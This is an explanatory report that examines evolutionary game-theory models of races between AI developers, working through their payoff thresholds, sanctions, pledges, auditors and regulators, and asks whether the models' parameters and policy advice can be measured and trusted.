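# How much should AI governance trust stylized evolutionary models of AI races?

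## What are evolutionary race models, and what would it mean to trust one?

An evolutionary race model is a mathematical model of competition between AI developers. Each developer chooses between safe development, which is slower and costs more, and unsafe development, which is faster but may end in disaster. Developers tend to copy whichever choice earns more. A modeller uses equations or a computer simulation to work out how common each choice becomes in the long run, then changes the rules, for instance by adding a fine for unsafe development, to see how the result changes.

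Most of these models build on the basic race model, which *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents as "directly useful for policy makers and researchers". The paper advises governments to restrain unsafe development in some races, leave it alone in others, and even encourage it in slow races with comparatively little danger. How much weight a government can give this advice depends on how far it can trust the model, and trusting a model can mean several different things.

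### From a payoff matrix to a population

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its basic tool is the payoff matrix, a table of what a player earns under each combination of choices. Suppose two companies race for a prize of 10,000 points. A company that takes safety precautions needs 100 rounds to finish. A company that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% risk of losing everything it has gained.

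Two safe companies finish together and split the prize, so each earns 50 points per round. A safe company racing an unsafe one finishes second and gets nothing. Its unsafe rival wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, or 150 points per round, but the 60% risk reduces that to 60 on average. Two unsafe companies split the 150 and face the same risk, so each averages 30.

| Average points per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
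|---|---|---|
| A safe company earns | 50 | 0 |
| An unsafe company earns | 60 | 30 |

Han and colleagues use these settings in one of their worked cases. The table leaves out the few points of income and cost that each round adds. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but two unsafe companies earn 30 each while two safe ones earn 50 each.

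The evolutionary step is to put the table into a population. Picture 100 developers, 90 of them safe and 10 unsafe, each equally likely to race any other. A safe developer then averages about 45 points and an unsafe one about 57. At each step one developer, picked at random, revises its strategy. Usually it looks at another developer and may imitate it; now and then it tries a strategy at random, as *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) describes the procedure. In the basic race model, a developer earning f_A copies one earning f_B with probability

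1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The selection intensity, β, sets how strongly differences in payoff affect imitation. When β is zero, a developer copies the one it looks at 50% of the time, whatever their payoffs. At 0.1, the default in the basic race model, a safe developer in this population who looks at an unsafe one copies it about 77% of the time, and at 0.01 about 53%. Developers therefore sometimes copy a strategy that earns less.

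As unsafe development spreads, everyone's earnings fall. Once 90 of the 100 developers are unsafe, they average about 33 points, while the 10 safe developers average fewer than 5 and so have even more reason to switch. Eventually all 100 are unsafe and earn 30 points each.

With imitation alone, the population would stay there forever, because nobody can copy a strategy that has died out. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) gives this as the reason for also letting developers try strategies at random. Modellers call the frequency of these trials the mutation rate (μ). If trials are rare, the population is nearly always uniform. Occasionally a single newcomer tries something else, and its strategy either disappears or takes over. With the payoffs above and β at 0.1, the strategy of one unsafe newcomer among 99 safe developers takes over about 65% of the time,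 while that of a safe newcomer among 99 unsafe developers almost never does.

The modeller uses such takeover probabilities to calculate the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run. In the example, the share for unsafe development is almost 100%. It is still about 88% when β is 0.001, and one half when β is zero. A race model's "prediction" of unsafe development is usually a number of this sort. It is a long-run average over many rounds of copying, so it doesn't give a date or describe a particular company.

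Besides the example's two strategies, Always Safe and Always Unsafe, the basic race model has a third called Conditionally Safe. It starts safe and from then on copies the rival's last move.

### Imitation in place of foresight

Players in classical game theory know the whole table, have consistent preferences and work out what an equally clever rival will do. There is no population and no copying. Both approaches give the same result for the table above, because a player with perfect foresight would choose unsafe development too.

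If the disaster risk is 70% instead of 60%, however, the two approaches no longer agree. An unsafe company now earns 45 against a safe rival and 22.5 against an unsafe one, while a safe company still earns 50 and 0, so each company does best by matching its rival. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, meaning combinations of choices that no player can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In one, both companies are safe, and in the other, both are unsafe. Two far-sighted companies that could talk to each other might well settle on safety, which earns each of them more than twice as much. Imitators mostly end up unsafe. Safe development spreads among them only if more than about 82% of the population is already safe, and the stationary distribution still puts nearly all its weight on unsafe development. In this case the gloomy forecast comes from the assumption about how developers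 learn, since the payoffs alone are consistent with either outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives two relevant reasons to assume imitation. People in experiments fall well short of the rationality that classical game theory requires; some prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Classical theory also doesn't explain change over time, and its founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, called it "thoroughly static". Evolutionary game theory began in biology, with questions such as why animals limit their fights, but the "evolution" can equally be a change in habits or beliefs. Race modellers were drawn to the theory because it describes change over time. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, argues that finding a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation first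 requires understanding how competition between developers unfolds and how rules change it.

These are decent reasons for dropping perfect foresight, but weaker reasons for replacing it with an evolutionary model. Some economists hoped that evolutionary models would settle which of several equilibria to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that this hope "does not seem to have been realised", because the several plausible learning rules and definitions of stability do not always agree. Companies also plan in a way that animals and creatures of habit do not.

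The basic race model has a hundred developers, but only a handful of companies compete at the front of the field. In *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, members of the team behind the model point out that there are hundreds of AI races, from marketing software to military hardware. On that reading, the developers are spread over many small races and learn from one another's successes. This probably fits the broad market for AI products better than a contest between three or four leading laboratories.

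### What makes the models stylized

Economists call a model stylized when it deliberately keeps only a few features of a situation, in simplified form. Nine numbers define the two-player version of the basic race model: the prize, the number of rounds, the speed advantage of unsafe development, the disaster probability, the income per round, the cost of safety per round, the chance that someone discovers unsafe work, the population size and the selection intensity. The usual values are round numbers, such as a prize of 10,000, a population of 100 and a speed advantage of 1.5. None of them is a measurement of an AI company. They make the model easy to follow, and the modeller varies some of them to see how the results change.

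The models simplify developers' choices to safe or unsafe, while real developers vary in how much they test and how well. Han says that the group kept to the two extremes to turn "an already expansive problem into a manageable discussion". *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a research agenda that covers AI regulation among other subjects, lists two other gaps in existing race models. They concentrate on winner-takes-all contests, although several AI products can coexist, and they leave out the users whose trust or distrust affects what developers earn.

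Han and colleagues wrote that theoretical models are necessary because there is "no easy access to data describing this AI race". They appealed to the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that the effects of a technology are hard to predict until it is highly developed and widely adopted. Four years later, Han's *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) still named the missing data as an unsolved problem for regulation, which requires estimates of the risks and gains of cutting corners when the figures usually do not exist early on.

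The shortage of data is a good reason to build a model. A government cannot wait for the race to finish before thinking about it, and building a model at least forces people to state their assumptions. But the same shortage makes the results hard to trust, because nobody can check them.

### Ways of checking a model, and what to trust it for

Modellers have several kinds of check, and their names are easy to confuse.

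Calibration means setting a model's parameters from data. A traffic engineer calibrates a simulation by filming a junction, timing how long drivers take to pull away, and entering that time. Race modellers have seldom been able to do anything similar, although *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) fitted the selection intensity to the choices of people playing a race game.

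Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. Weather forecasters do this when they run one model many times from slightly different starting temperatures and compare the predicted storms. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.1, which shifts the result from 88% to almost 100% unsafe, is a very small sensitivity analysis. Han and colleagues reran part of their model with three values of β and found the same broad pattern each time.

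A model's result is robust if it persists when the model's assumptions change. Suppose a new lane shortens the queue in a traffic model where drivers never change their route. That result is robust if the queue also shrinks when drivers can look for a better route.

A well-known example from outside AI shows how much a model's result can depend on who meets whom. Two people must divide a cake, and if their demands add up to more than the whole, neither gets any. The philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated populations of imitators playing this game, with everyone equally likely to meet everyone else, and found that they arrived at equal shares about 62% of the time. If the payoffs and learning rule stay the same but players meet others who make the same demand somewhat more often than they would by chance, equal division becomes almost certain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

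Validation, finally, means comparing the model's output with observations that the modeller did not use to build it. A weather service does this when it checks last winter's forecasts against the rain that fell. This is the hardest check for race models, because there is only one history of AI development and it is still under way. Experiments can partly substitute for historical observations. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* calls for experiments to test both the assumptions and the predictions of models in a neighbouring field, which studies the evolution of behaviour among people who delegate decisions to AI.

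A model that passes one kind of check still needs the others. It may give the same answer for all parameter values and still be wrong, if all its versions share a mistake.

A model needs more or fewer of these checks depending on how it is used. The least demanding use is to show that something is possible. For example, the payoff matrix above shows that companies can all end up worse off even when each does what is best for itself. Checking the arithmetic is enough to confirm this, without any measurements. The result refutes the view that competition must always weed out reckless companies.

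Trusting a model for its mechanism is a bigger step. The mechanism here is that unsafe developers win, and others notice and copy them. Trusting the model for this means believing that the same process happens among actual AI companies. Algebra cannot establish that without evidence about whether companies cut safety work when a rival pulls ahead, and whether cutting it makes them faster.

Governments mostly want to know the direction of a policy's effect, meaning whether it would make matters better or worse. The advice of Han and colleagues to regulate some races and spare others is a claim about direction, and in their model the direction can reverse when one number changes. If the disaster risk in the example is 20% instead of 60%, two unsafe companies earn 60 points each per round, while two safe ones still earn 50. A rule that makes everyone safe then lowers developers' earnings, which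 are all that the basic race model counts as social welfare, whereas at 60% it raised them. To trust the model on direction, a government needs either at least a rough estimate of the real disaster risk or a demonstration that the direction is the same at every plausible value.

The most demanding use of a race model is to predict the size of an effect. In the example, a fine of just over 30 points per round would give safe development a higher payoff against any rival. But points are not money, and a regulator can't use the figure until someone has calibrated the prize and the risk and then validated the result. Forecasters can trust a purely statistical estimate of tomorrow's rainfall, without explaining why it rains, if a long record of past forecasts shows how often the method errs. Race models have no such record, so for now any confidence in their numbers has to rest on the mechanism.

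## How does the basic model arrive at its policy advice?

Han and colleagues base their advice on short races on two thresholds for the disaster probability, both of which follow from a few lines of algebra. Above the lower threshold, developers would earn more if all of them were safe. Above the higher one, copying one another leads them to be safe without outside pressure. Between the two thresholds, developers end up unsafe even though they would earn more if all of them were safe, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation there.

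### The rules of the race

In the two-player version, two companies work towards the same goal, and in every round each either takes safety precautions or skips them. Seven numbers determine what they earn.

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Rounds that a safe company needs to finish | 100 in a short race, 1,000,000 in a long one |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| b | Income per round from AI products, for both companies together | 4 |
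| c | Cost of safety precautions per round | 1 |
| s | Speed advantage of an unsafe company | 1.5 |
| p_r | Disaster probability | varies from 0 to 1 |
| p_fo | Probability per round that someone discovers unsafe work | varies from 0 to 1 |

The companies share the income b in proportion to their speed. Two safe companies receive 2 points each and spend 1 on precautions, so each keeps 1. Two unsafe companies keep 2 each. When a safe company races an unsafe one, the unsafe company is faster and receives 2.4 points, while the safe one receives 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after spending 1 on precautions.

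The prize and the risk of disaster work as in the earlier example, and a company that skips safety only half the time faces half the risk.

Detection is the only form of regulation in the basic model, which has no regulator that could block a product or disqualify a winner. If someone discovers a company's unsafe work, the company earns nothing in that round, but it keeps its speed and can still win the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version, in which the company goes on losing income in later rounds. This made no difference in short races, because the prize still went to the fastest company.

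The three strategies are Always Safe (AS), Always Unsafe (AU) and Conditionally Safe (CS). CS companies copy a rival's last move, which promotes cooperation in many other repeated games.

### Two thresholds for a short race

If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 points per round, and a few points of income and cost hardly matter beside it. Han and colleagues call this the early regime. Leaving out the small terms turns every payoff into a multiple of B/W, the prize per round:

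| Payoff in units of B/W | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS earns | 1/2 | 0 |
| AU earns | (1 − p_r)s | (1 − p_r)s/2 |

This generalizes the earlier payoff matrix. An unsafe winner needs only W/s rounds to finish, so it earns s times as much per round, and it keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p_r.

Developers are jointly better off safe if two safe companies earn more than two unsafe ones:

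1/2 > (1 − p_r)s/2, which means p_r > 1 − 1/s.

To find out which strategy copying favours, the paper uses risk dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to play either of the two. In a large population, a lone newcomer with the risk-dominant strategy is also more likely to take over than a lone newcomer with the other one. Adding up each row of the table shows when safety is risk-dominant:

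1/2 + 0 > (1 − p_r)s + (1 − p_r)s/2, which means p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 appears because an unsafe company wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half the prize against an unsafe one, while a safe company wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. The innovation zone is below 33%, where developers earn more by being unsafe and end up unsafe by copying one another. The compliance zone is above 78%, where they earn more by being safe and copying makes them safe. The dilemma zone is in between, where developers would earn more if they were all safe but end up unsafe. This zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to 67%. Between 67% and 78% it is the matching game, in which imitators mostly end up unsafe, unlike far-sighted companies. Putting the small terms back in barely moves the boundaries. Without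 detection, for example, the lower one rises from 33.3% to 33.8%.

Conditionally Safe (CS) companies do not change these thresholds. After one safe round, a CS company sees that its rival has skipped safety and does the same, but the rival is already ahead and stays ahead, so the CS company loses the whole prize.

This is a severe version of winner-takes-all. If unsafe development were only 1% faster, it would still win everything, and the dilemma zone would run from 1% to 67%. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists several arrangements under which AI development need not be an arms race, including joint safety testing by rival laboratories and the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits more widely.

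More competitors make the dilemma worse. With N companies in one race, the lower threshold doesn't change, but the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five companies and a speed advantage of 1.5, the upper threshold is 94%. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe company, which is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. The compliance zone therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of companies grows.

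The innovation zone depends on the model counting earnings per round rather than per race. Two unsafe companies that split the same prize as two safe ones earn more per round because they finish sooner. If the model counted earnings per race, any disaster probability above 1% would make safety the better joint choice, and the innovation zone would nearly disappear. Counting per round makes sense for companies that enter a new race as soon as the last one ends, but less sense for a single contest, such as a race to build the first AI that surpasses people at everything, unless finishing early is valuable in itself. The warning against over-regulating short races depends on the innovation zone, so it is much weaker for that kind of contest.

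Han and colleagues also report that their results hold if a disaster hits the safe rival as well as the company that caused it. For short races this is an easy test, because a safe company that loses to an unsafe one has earned almost nothing that a disaster could take away.

### Why the advice reverses in a long race

Over a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 points per round, so companies depend mainly on income from their products. Han and colleagues call this the late regime. The cost of precautions was negligible before, but it now takes half of what two safe companies earn.

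Suppose the disaster probability is 40% and nobody detects unsafe work. Two safe companies earn 1 point each per round, while two unsafe ones earn 2 each, or 1.2 on average after disasters, so developers are jointly better off unsafe. But copying favours Conditionally Safe companies over unsafe ones. A Conditionally Safe company earns 1 against another of its kind and almost 2 against an unsafe rival, because it skips safety too from the second round on. An unsafe company earns about 1.2 against either. Developers therefore end up acting more safely than is best for their joint earnings.

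Without detection, this reversed dilemma occurs when the probability of disaster is between 25% and 50%. In such races, the paper concludes that "unsafe behaviour (speedy innovation) should be promoted to increase social welfare" and recommends less monitoring.

The example depends on a questionable detail in the payoffs. Against an unsafe rival, a CS company skips safety in every round but the first, but the formula for its earnings leaves out the disaster risk. If it faced the same 40% risk as its rival, it would earn 1.2 instead of 2 in that match, and copying would favour unsafe development, which is also in the joint interest. The reversed dilemma would disappear wherever detection is rare. Han and colleagues get the same shift in the CS threshold when they let a disaster wipe out the rival's gains too.

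The reversal still occurs where detection is common, but for a different reason. When someone discovers a company's unsafe work, the rival collects the whole income of that round. At a detection probability of 50%, this helps Always Safe companies so much that copying favours them at any disaster probability, even though developers would jointly earn more by being unsafe whenever that probability is below 33%. This part of the advice to relax monitoring doesn't depend on how CS companies fare in a disaster.

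"Social welfare" here covers only developers' earnings, so any harm to users and the public would strengthen the case for safety. In the 40% example, a government that followed the advice would encourage companies to run a 40% risk of disaster to raise their average earnings from 1 point to 1.2. Whether it should do so depends almost entirely on who else the disaster would hurt.

### From the zones to published advice

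For short races, Han and colleagues advise policymakers to check first whether the race is in the dilemma zone, where regulation that makes developers act safely raises welfare. In the compliance zone such regulation has no effect, and in the innovation zone it sacrifices the gains from speed. The paper therefore opposes applying the same rules to every race.

The team's article in The Conversation reduces this to a rule of thumb. It advises governments to regulate "AI sprints" and says that regulating "AI marathons" is less urgent and could stifle them. The rule omits the condition on disaster probability, so someone who had read only the article would regulate every sprint, including those where that probability is below 33% and the paper warns that regulation does damage.

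Length is also a poor guide by itself. A race counts as short in the model if the prize per round is far larger than the income from products, so the size of the prize matters as much as the number of rounds. If the prize were 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, a race of 10,000 rounds would have the same prize per round as the standard short race. Companies that expect an enormous reward could therefore be in a "short" race that lasts for decades. To apply the advice, a regulator would have to compare the prize companies hope for with what their products earn today.

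When Han and colleagues published the work in a journal, they changed "the race for AI supremacy" in the title to "an Idealised AI Race". The new title is more accurate, especially when the model is applied to regulation. The basic model can show that developers would gain if something made them all act safely, but not which rule would do so or what side effects it would have. Later models add specific rules and institutions to fill this gap.

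### Adding sanctions, pledges, auditors and users

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe companies intervene in the race. Some slow down a rival that has skipped safety, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, and lose some of their own speed. Others speed up a safe rival by sharing staff or knowledge, and also lose some speed. Sanctions reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone, even if they are fairly inefficient. But if a sanction slows its target a great deal and the company imposing it only a little, that company overtakes the target and wins the prize. Sanctions then also spread in the innovation zone, where developers would jointly earn more without them. Rewards avoid this problem but usually have a weaker effect in the dilemma zone, partly because ordinary safe companies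 accept help without giving any and so displace the companies that give it. The paper recommends rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. The preference for rewards makes sense if too much regulation is about as bad as too little. If a disaster would also hurt outsiders, the stronger effect of sanctions may be worth some lost speed.

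Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argue in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that a government could avoid identifying the zone if companies were free to opt out. Before the race, each company may pledge to be safe, and the pledge takes effect if both make it. Either the rival or a public institution then slows down any company that breaks it, while a company that never pledged may skip safety without penalty. In the innovation zone, most companies take risks without pledging. In the lower-risk part of the dilemma zone, most pledge, keep their word and punish cheats, and at higher risks most are safe without a pledge. Refusing to pledge brings little advantage in the dilemma zone, because a willing rival then skips safety too, so the refuser gets no head start. If punishment is inefficient, however, some companies pledge and then cheat.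 The scheme also leaves developers, rather than the government, to judge the risk, which they learn about from one another's gains and losses. That should work better for frequent small failures than for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Governments could also pay private auditors to inspect AI companies. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model 50 companies and 50 auditors and ask what the payment should depend on. In their main example, a good auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies but spends 1 point on tools and staff, while a poor auditor catches none. Companies can see which kind they face before they choose how to behave. Suppose the government pays 1.2 points for every unsafe company caught. Companies then behave safely under good auditors, who find nothing, earn nothing and stop investing, so the companies become unsafe again. The government could instead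 pay every auditor 1.2 points and take the money back if an unsafe company slips through. A good auditor of safe companies then makes a profit of 0.2 and a poor auditor of unsafe ones makes nothing, so auditors gain by investing. This works only if the government can find out later what the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues concede that large companies may be more forward-looking and less inclined to imitate than the model assumes. But the case against paying per catch does not depend on imitation, since they show that far-sighted auditors and companies would reach the same outcome. A small market is a bigger problem, because Bova (2024), the published version of *Both eyes open*, reports that the recommended payments do less good when there are about ten AI companies instead of 50.

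*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds users, modelling three populations that each learn by imitation. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. In the simplest version, enforcement costs regulators money and brings them nothing in return, so they stop enforcing, however heavily developers are fined. In another version, users can see a regulator's record and adopt AI only when the record is good. Regulators receive their funding of 4 points only if users adopt, so enforcement is worthwhile at a cost of 0.5, and all three groups can end up cooperating. At a cost of 5, enforcement costs more than it brings in, and safe development does not take hold. The policy conclusion is to make competent regulation cheaper and its quality visible to users. But the model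 has no speed advantage and no prize for finishing first, and Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully capture the race between companies, so it is better evidence about regulators' incentives than about what racing developers would do.

Payments for catching unsafe developers have a negligible effect in *Both eyes open*. In *Trust AI Regulation?* they can produce some enforcement and some safe development, provided that even unsafe AI is of some use to users. Regulators in that model relax once developers behave safely and return when they stop, and the cycle repeats. An important difference between the models is that companies in *Both eyes open* see the quality of their auditor before they act, while developers in *Trust AI Regulation?* cannot adjust to the regulator they face. A government considering bounties would need to know which assumption is closer to the truth,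 which it could learn by asking how much companies know about their auditors in advance.

### Use by governments

No government body is known to have used any of these models to write, assess or reject a rule, though officials may have consulted them without saying so. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, funded part of the research through a $224,747 grant to Han at Teesside University, titled *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race*. Han and colleagues also acknowledge funding from the Portuguese science foundation FCT and the European FLAG-ERA programme.

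So far, policy has influenced the models more than the models have influenced policy. Alalawi and colleagues cite the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute as an example of the investment in expertise that they recommend. Han and colleagues discuss the European Union's draft AI law in their work on pledges, but leave to future research how well the draft agrees with their results. The draft classified AI by identifiable risks, not by the length of the race, which the basic model treats as decisive.

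## Can the parameters be measured, and how much do they matter?

The basic race model recommends sorting AI races by length and risk, so a regulator would need numbers for both. To get them, the regulator would have to know what each parameter corresponds to in the AI industry and whether anyone could measure it. Some of the parameters have little effect on the model's advice, which makes the job easier.

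### Which numbers the advice depends on

If the prize, the income from products and the cost of safety all doubled, the thresholds would stay the same, although imitators would respond more strongly to the larger differences in payoff, as if β had doubled. The prize (B), the number of rounds (W), the income (b) and the cost of safety (c) therefore affect the thresholds only through two ratios. One is the prize divided by everything the companies earn from products during a safe race, B/(W × b). The other is the cost of safety divided by income, c/b. The length of a round cancels out, so nobody has to decide whether it stands for a week or a year.

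In the standard short race, the prize is 25 times as large as all the product income. In the long race it is 0.25% of that income. At these extremes more parameters drop out. The two thresholds for a short race, 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), contain only the speed advantage. For a long race, Han and colleagues show that developers are jointly better off safe if

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − p_fo²)).

Here the cost of safety and the chance of detection replace the speed advantage, so a regulator would need different data for the two kinds of race.

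### How much time does skipping safety save?

The best public evidence on the speed advantage concerns safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds from the same report that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week two years later.

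To calculate a speed advantage from these figures, we also need to know how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a model and then tests it. The table shows how much faster the company would be if it skipped the tests, and the resulting two thresholds for a short race.

| Testing time | Speed advantage | Developers jointly better off safe above | Copying favours safety above |
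|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.02 | 2% | 67% |
| 10 days | 1.03 | 3% | 68% |
| 90 days | 1.25 | 20% | 73% |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 33% | 78% |

The usual speed advantage of 1.5 therefore fits the testing of GPT-4 fairly well, if building the model took about 12 months. If building a model takes only six months, skipping the same tests gives a speed advantage of 2. A company that tests for only a week would gain almost no speed by skipping its tests.

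The speed advantage also depends on what the regulator requires, since a stricter definition of "safe" makes skipping safety more tempting. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies wait a fixed number of days before they use a new model internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The table would put the speed advantage at 1.03 for the 10-day wait and 1.25 for the 90-day wait, but both figures are probably too high because companies could keep training the model during the wait. A regulator therefore has to estimate the speed advantage separately for each rule it considers.

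As testing time increases from a week to six months, the lower threshold rises from 2% to 33%, while the upper one rises only from 67% to 78%. A poor estimate of the speed advantage would therefore have little effect on a forecast of whether copying leads developers to be safe, but it could seriously distort the judgement of whether they would earn more by being safe.

Companies could use their own project records to estimate how much time they lose to safety tests. They would have to exclude tests that run alongside other work without delaying it, and count the time lost later when skipped tests let a fault reach a finished product. Han and colleagues acknowledge that discovering unsafe work might lengthen the race, but their model leaves this out. If repairs take longer than the tests would have, unsafe development is slower overall and the dilemma disappears.

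### How likely is a disaster?

The disaster probability, p_r, is much harder to estimate. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This figure can't be used for p_r, because the researchers were considering the whole industry with whatever precautions it takes, while p_r is the risk for one company that takes none. The model's "disasters" also include events that harm only the company, such as a court judgment that bankrupts it.

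The direct way to measure p_r would be to count disasters. Suppose a regulator could observe companies that always skip safety, each with the same independent risk, and none of them had a disaster. It would need eight completed races to be 95% confident that the risk is below 33%, and about 300 to be equally confident that it is below 1%. Nobody has such a record. Most real companies also take some precautions, so the regulator would have to extrapolate from them to a company that takes none. This is easy in the basic race model, where risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which a company skips safety, but that proportionality is a guess. More capable AI may also be more dangerous, in which case a good record with older systems would be weak evidence that the next one is safe.

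Laboratory experiments do not help estimate the probability of disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han set it themselves in their race game, so their data can show how people react to a given risk but not how large the risk is in the AI industry.

Insurers estimate the risk of rare disasters from comparable cases. They could do something similar here for the ordinary ways a company can ruin itself, such as product liability or a ban, but they would have no comparable cases for an unprecedented catastrophe. A regulator might therefore learn the commercial part of p_r fairly well and still know almost nothing about the catastrophic part, which worries people most.

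### What is the prize worth, and does the winner get all of it?

The size of the prize determines whether a race counts as short or long, and therefore whether the advice is to restrain unsafe development or encourage it. Han and colleagues count races as long beyond about 10,000 rounds. A calculation for this report, based on their payoff formulas, gives a more general threshold. With the usual values and no detection, the advice reverses when the prize falls to about 27% of the total product income earned during the race, which happens at roughly 9,100 rounds.

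A regulator therefore only has to know whether the prize is well above or well below about a quarter of product income. Company accounts show product income, but the prize exists only in people's expectations, and a company's market value is a poor guide to it. The $300 billion valuation of OpenAI reported by City AM combined what investors expected from ordinary products with what they hoped for from winning, reduced by the chance of losing. The length of the race is at least as hard to estimate. Han and colleagues note that experts' expectations about when AI will reach such goals differ widely between fields and regions. Still, companies racing to build the first AI that surpasses people at everything presumably expect a prize far above a quarter of product income, so uncertainty about its exact size makes no difference in their case.

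It matters more whether the winner really takes everything. In the basic race model, the loser's share of the prize is effectively another parameter, fixed at zero. Another original calculation shows how much depends on it. Take a short race with a speed advantage of 1.5 and give the slower company a share φ of the prize. Copying then favours safety when

p_r > 1 − (1/2 + φ) / (s(3/2 − φ)).

If the loser gets a quarter of the prize, this threshold drops from 78% to 60%. If the loser gets half, it drops to 33%, which is also the point where safety becomes jointly better, so the dilemma zone disappears. The market shares and profits of second-place companies would be useful evidence of how much the loser gets, and people can collect this data without waiting for a disaster.

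In a long race, the prize hardly matters, and the ratio of safety costs to income becomes important. Without detection, the zone in which Han and colleagues would encourage unsafe development runs from c/b to 2c/b. With the usual values, a safe company racing another spends half its income on safety, and the zone runs from 25% to 50%. If the company spent a tenth, the zone would run from 5% to 10%. Companies could calculate this ratio from their accounts, although they would have to decide how much of their testing is for safety and how much they would need anyway to make a working product.

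### Who would find out?

The chance of detection barely affects the result in short races but has a large effect in long ones. With the usual income and cost, developers are jointly better off being safe when the disaster probability is above 50% if nobody ever detects unsafe work, 33% if the chance of detection is 50% per round, and 2% if it is 70%. Han and colleagues also find that in long races with a high disaster probability, developers' average earnings peak at an intermediate level of monitoring.

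Outsiders cannot see much of the work that would count as unsafe. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not safeguarded the models they run internally. According to Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but there are doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Access alone is also not enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure that the access companies have promised leads to useful results.

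Ecologists have a method for counting animals they can't all catch, and it can also estimate how many violations inspectors miss. Suppose two teams independently inspect the same companies. The first finds ten violations and the second finds eight, including four that the first also found. The first team therefore probably catches about half of all violations, and the total is probably about 20. The method would overstate detection if some violations were too well hidden for either team to find, but it would still be far better than choosing a detection rate between 0 and 1 without data.

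Even a good estimate of that kind would not be p_fo, because the model assumes that customers abandon a product as soon as anyone detects unsafe work. The press reported OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025, and OpenAI did not lose its income, though shorter testing may not count as "unsafe" development in the model's sense. p_fo must therefore be the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance that customers then leave, and the second chance could be very small.

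### Five developers instead of a hundred

The number of developers is the easiest parameter to measure, because a regulator can count them. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of.

The number of companies competing in one race is separate from the number there are to learn from. In the two-company version, each race has two competitors from a population of 100. If the population has only five companies, still racing in pairs, the upper threshold for a short race rises from 78% to 85% under the formulas of Han and colleagues. This happens because a company never races itself. A lone unsafe company races only safe rivals, which it beats, while the safe companies race one another less often than they would in a large population.

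Han and colleagues' threshold of 94% for five-company races applies when the five come from a large population, so that some races happen to have only safe competitors. If the world has only five companies and all compete in the same race, a single unsafe one always takes the prize from the others. It always earns more than they do, so copying favours unsafe development at any disaster probability below 100%, and the compliance zone disappears. A more realistic number of companies thus makes the model's forecast for short races more pessimistic, provided that companies learn by imitation and the winner takes everything.

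For long races, the fixed values of income and cost cause problems when the number of companies changes, because all the companies share the income b but each pays the full cost c. If five safe companies shared an income of 4, each would receive 0.8 and spend 1 on safety, so they could never be jointly better off safe. For their long-race simulations with several companies, Han and colleagues set the income to 6. Even so, five companies without detection are jointly better off safe only if the disaster probability is above 83%, compared with 33% for two companies with the same income. This difference comes from assuming that five companies have no more customers between them than two. It would vanish if income grew in proportion to the number of companies, so it isn't evidence that crowded markets should take more risks.

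### Changing one number at a time, or all of them

Regulators cannot measure every parameter at once, so they would like to know which one to investigate first. Sensitivity analysis can identify it, but the result depends on the method used.

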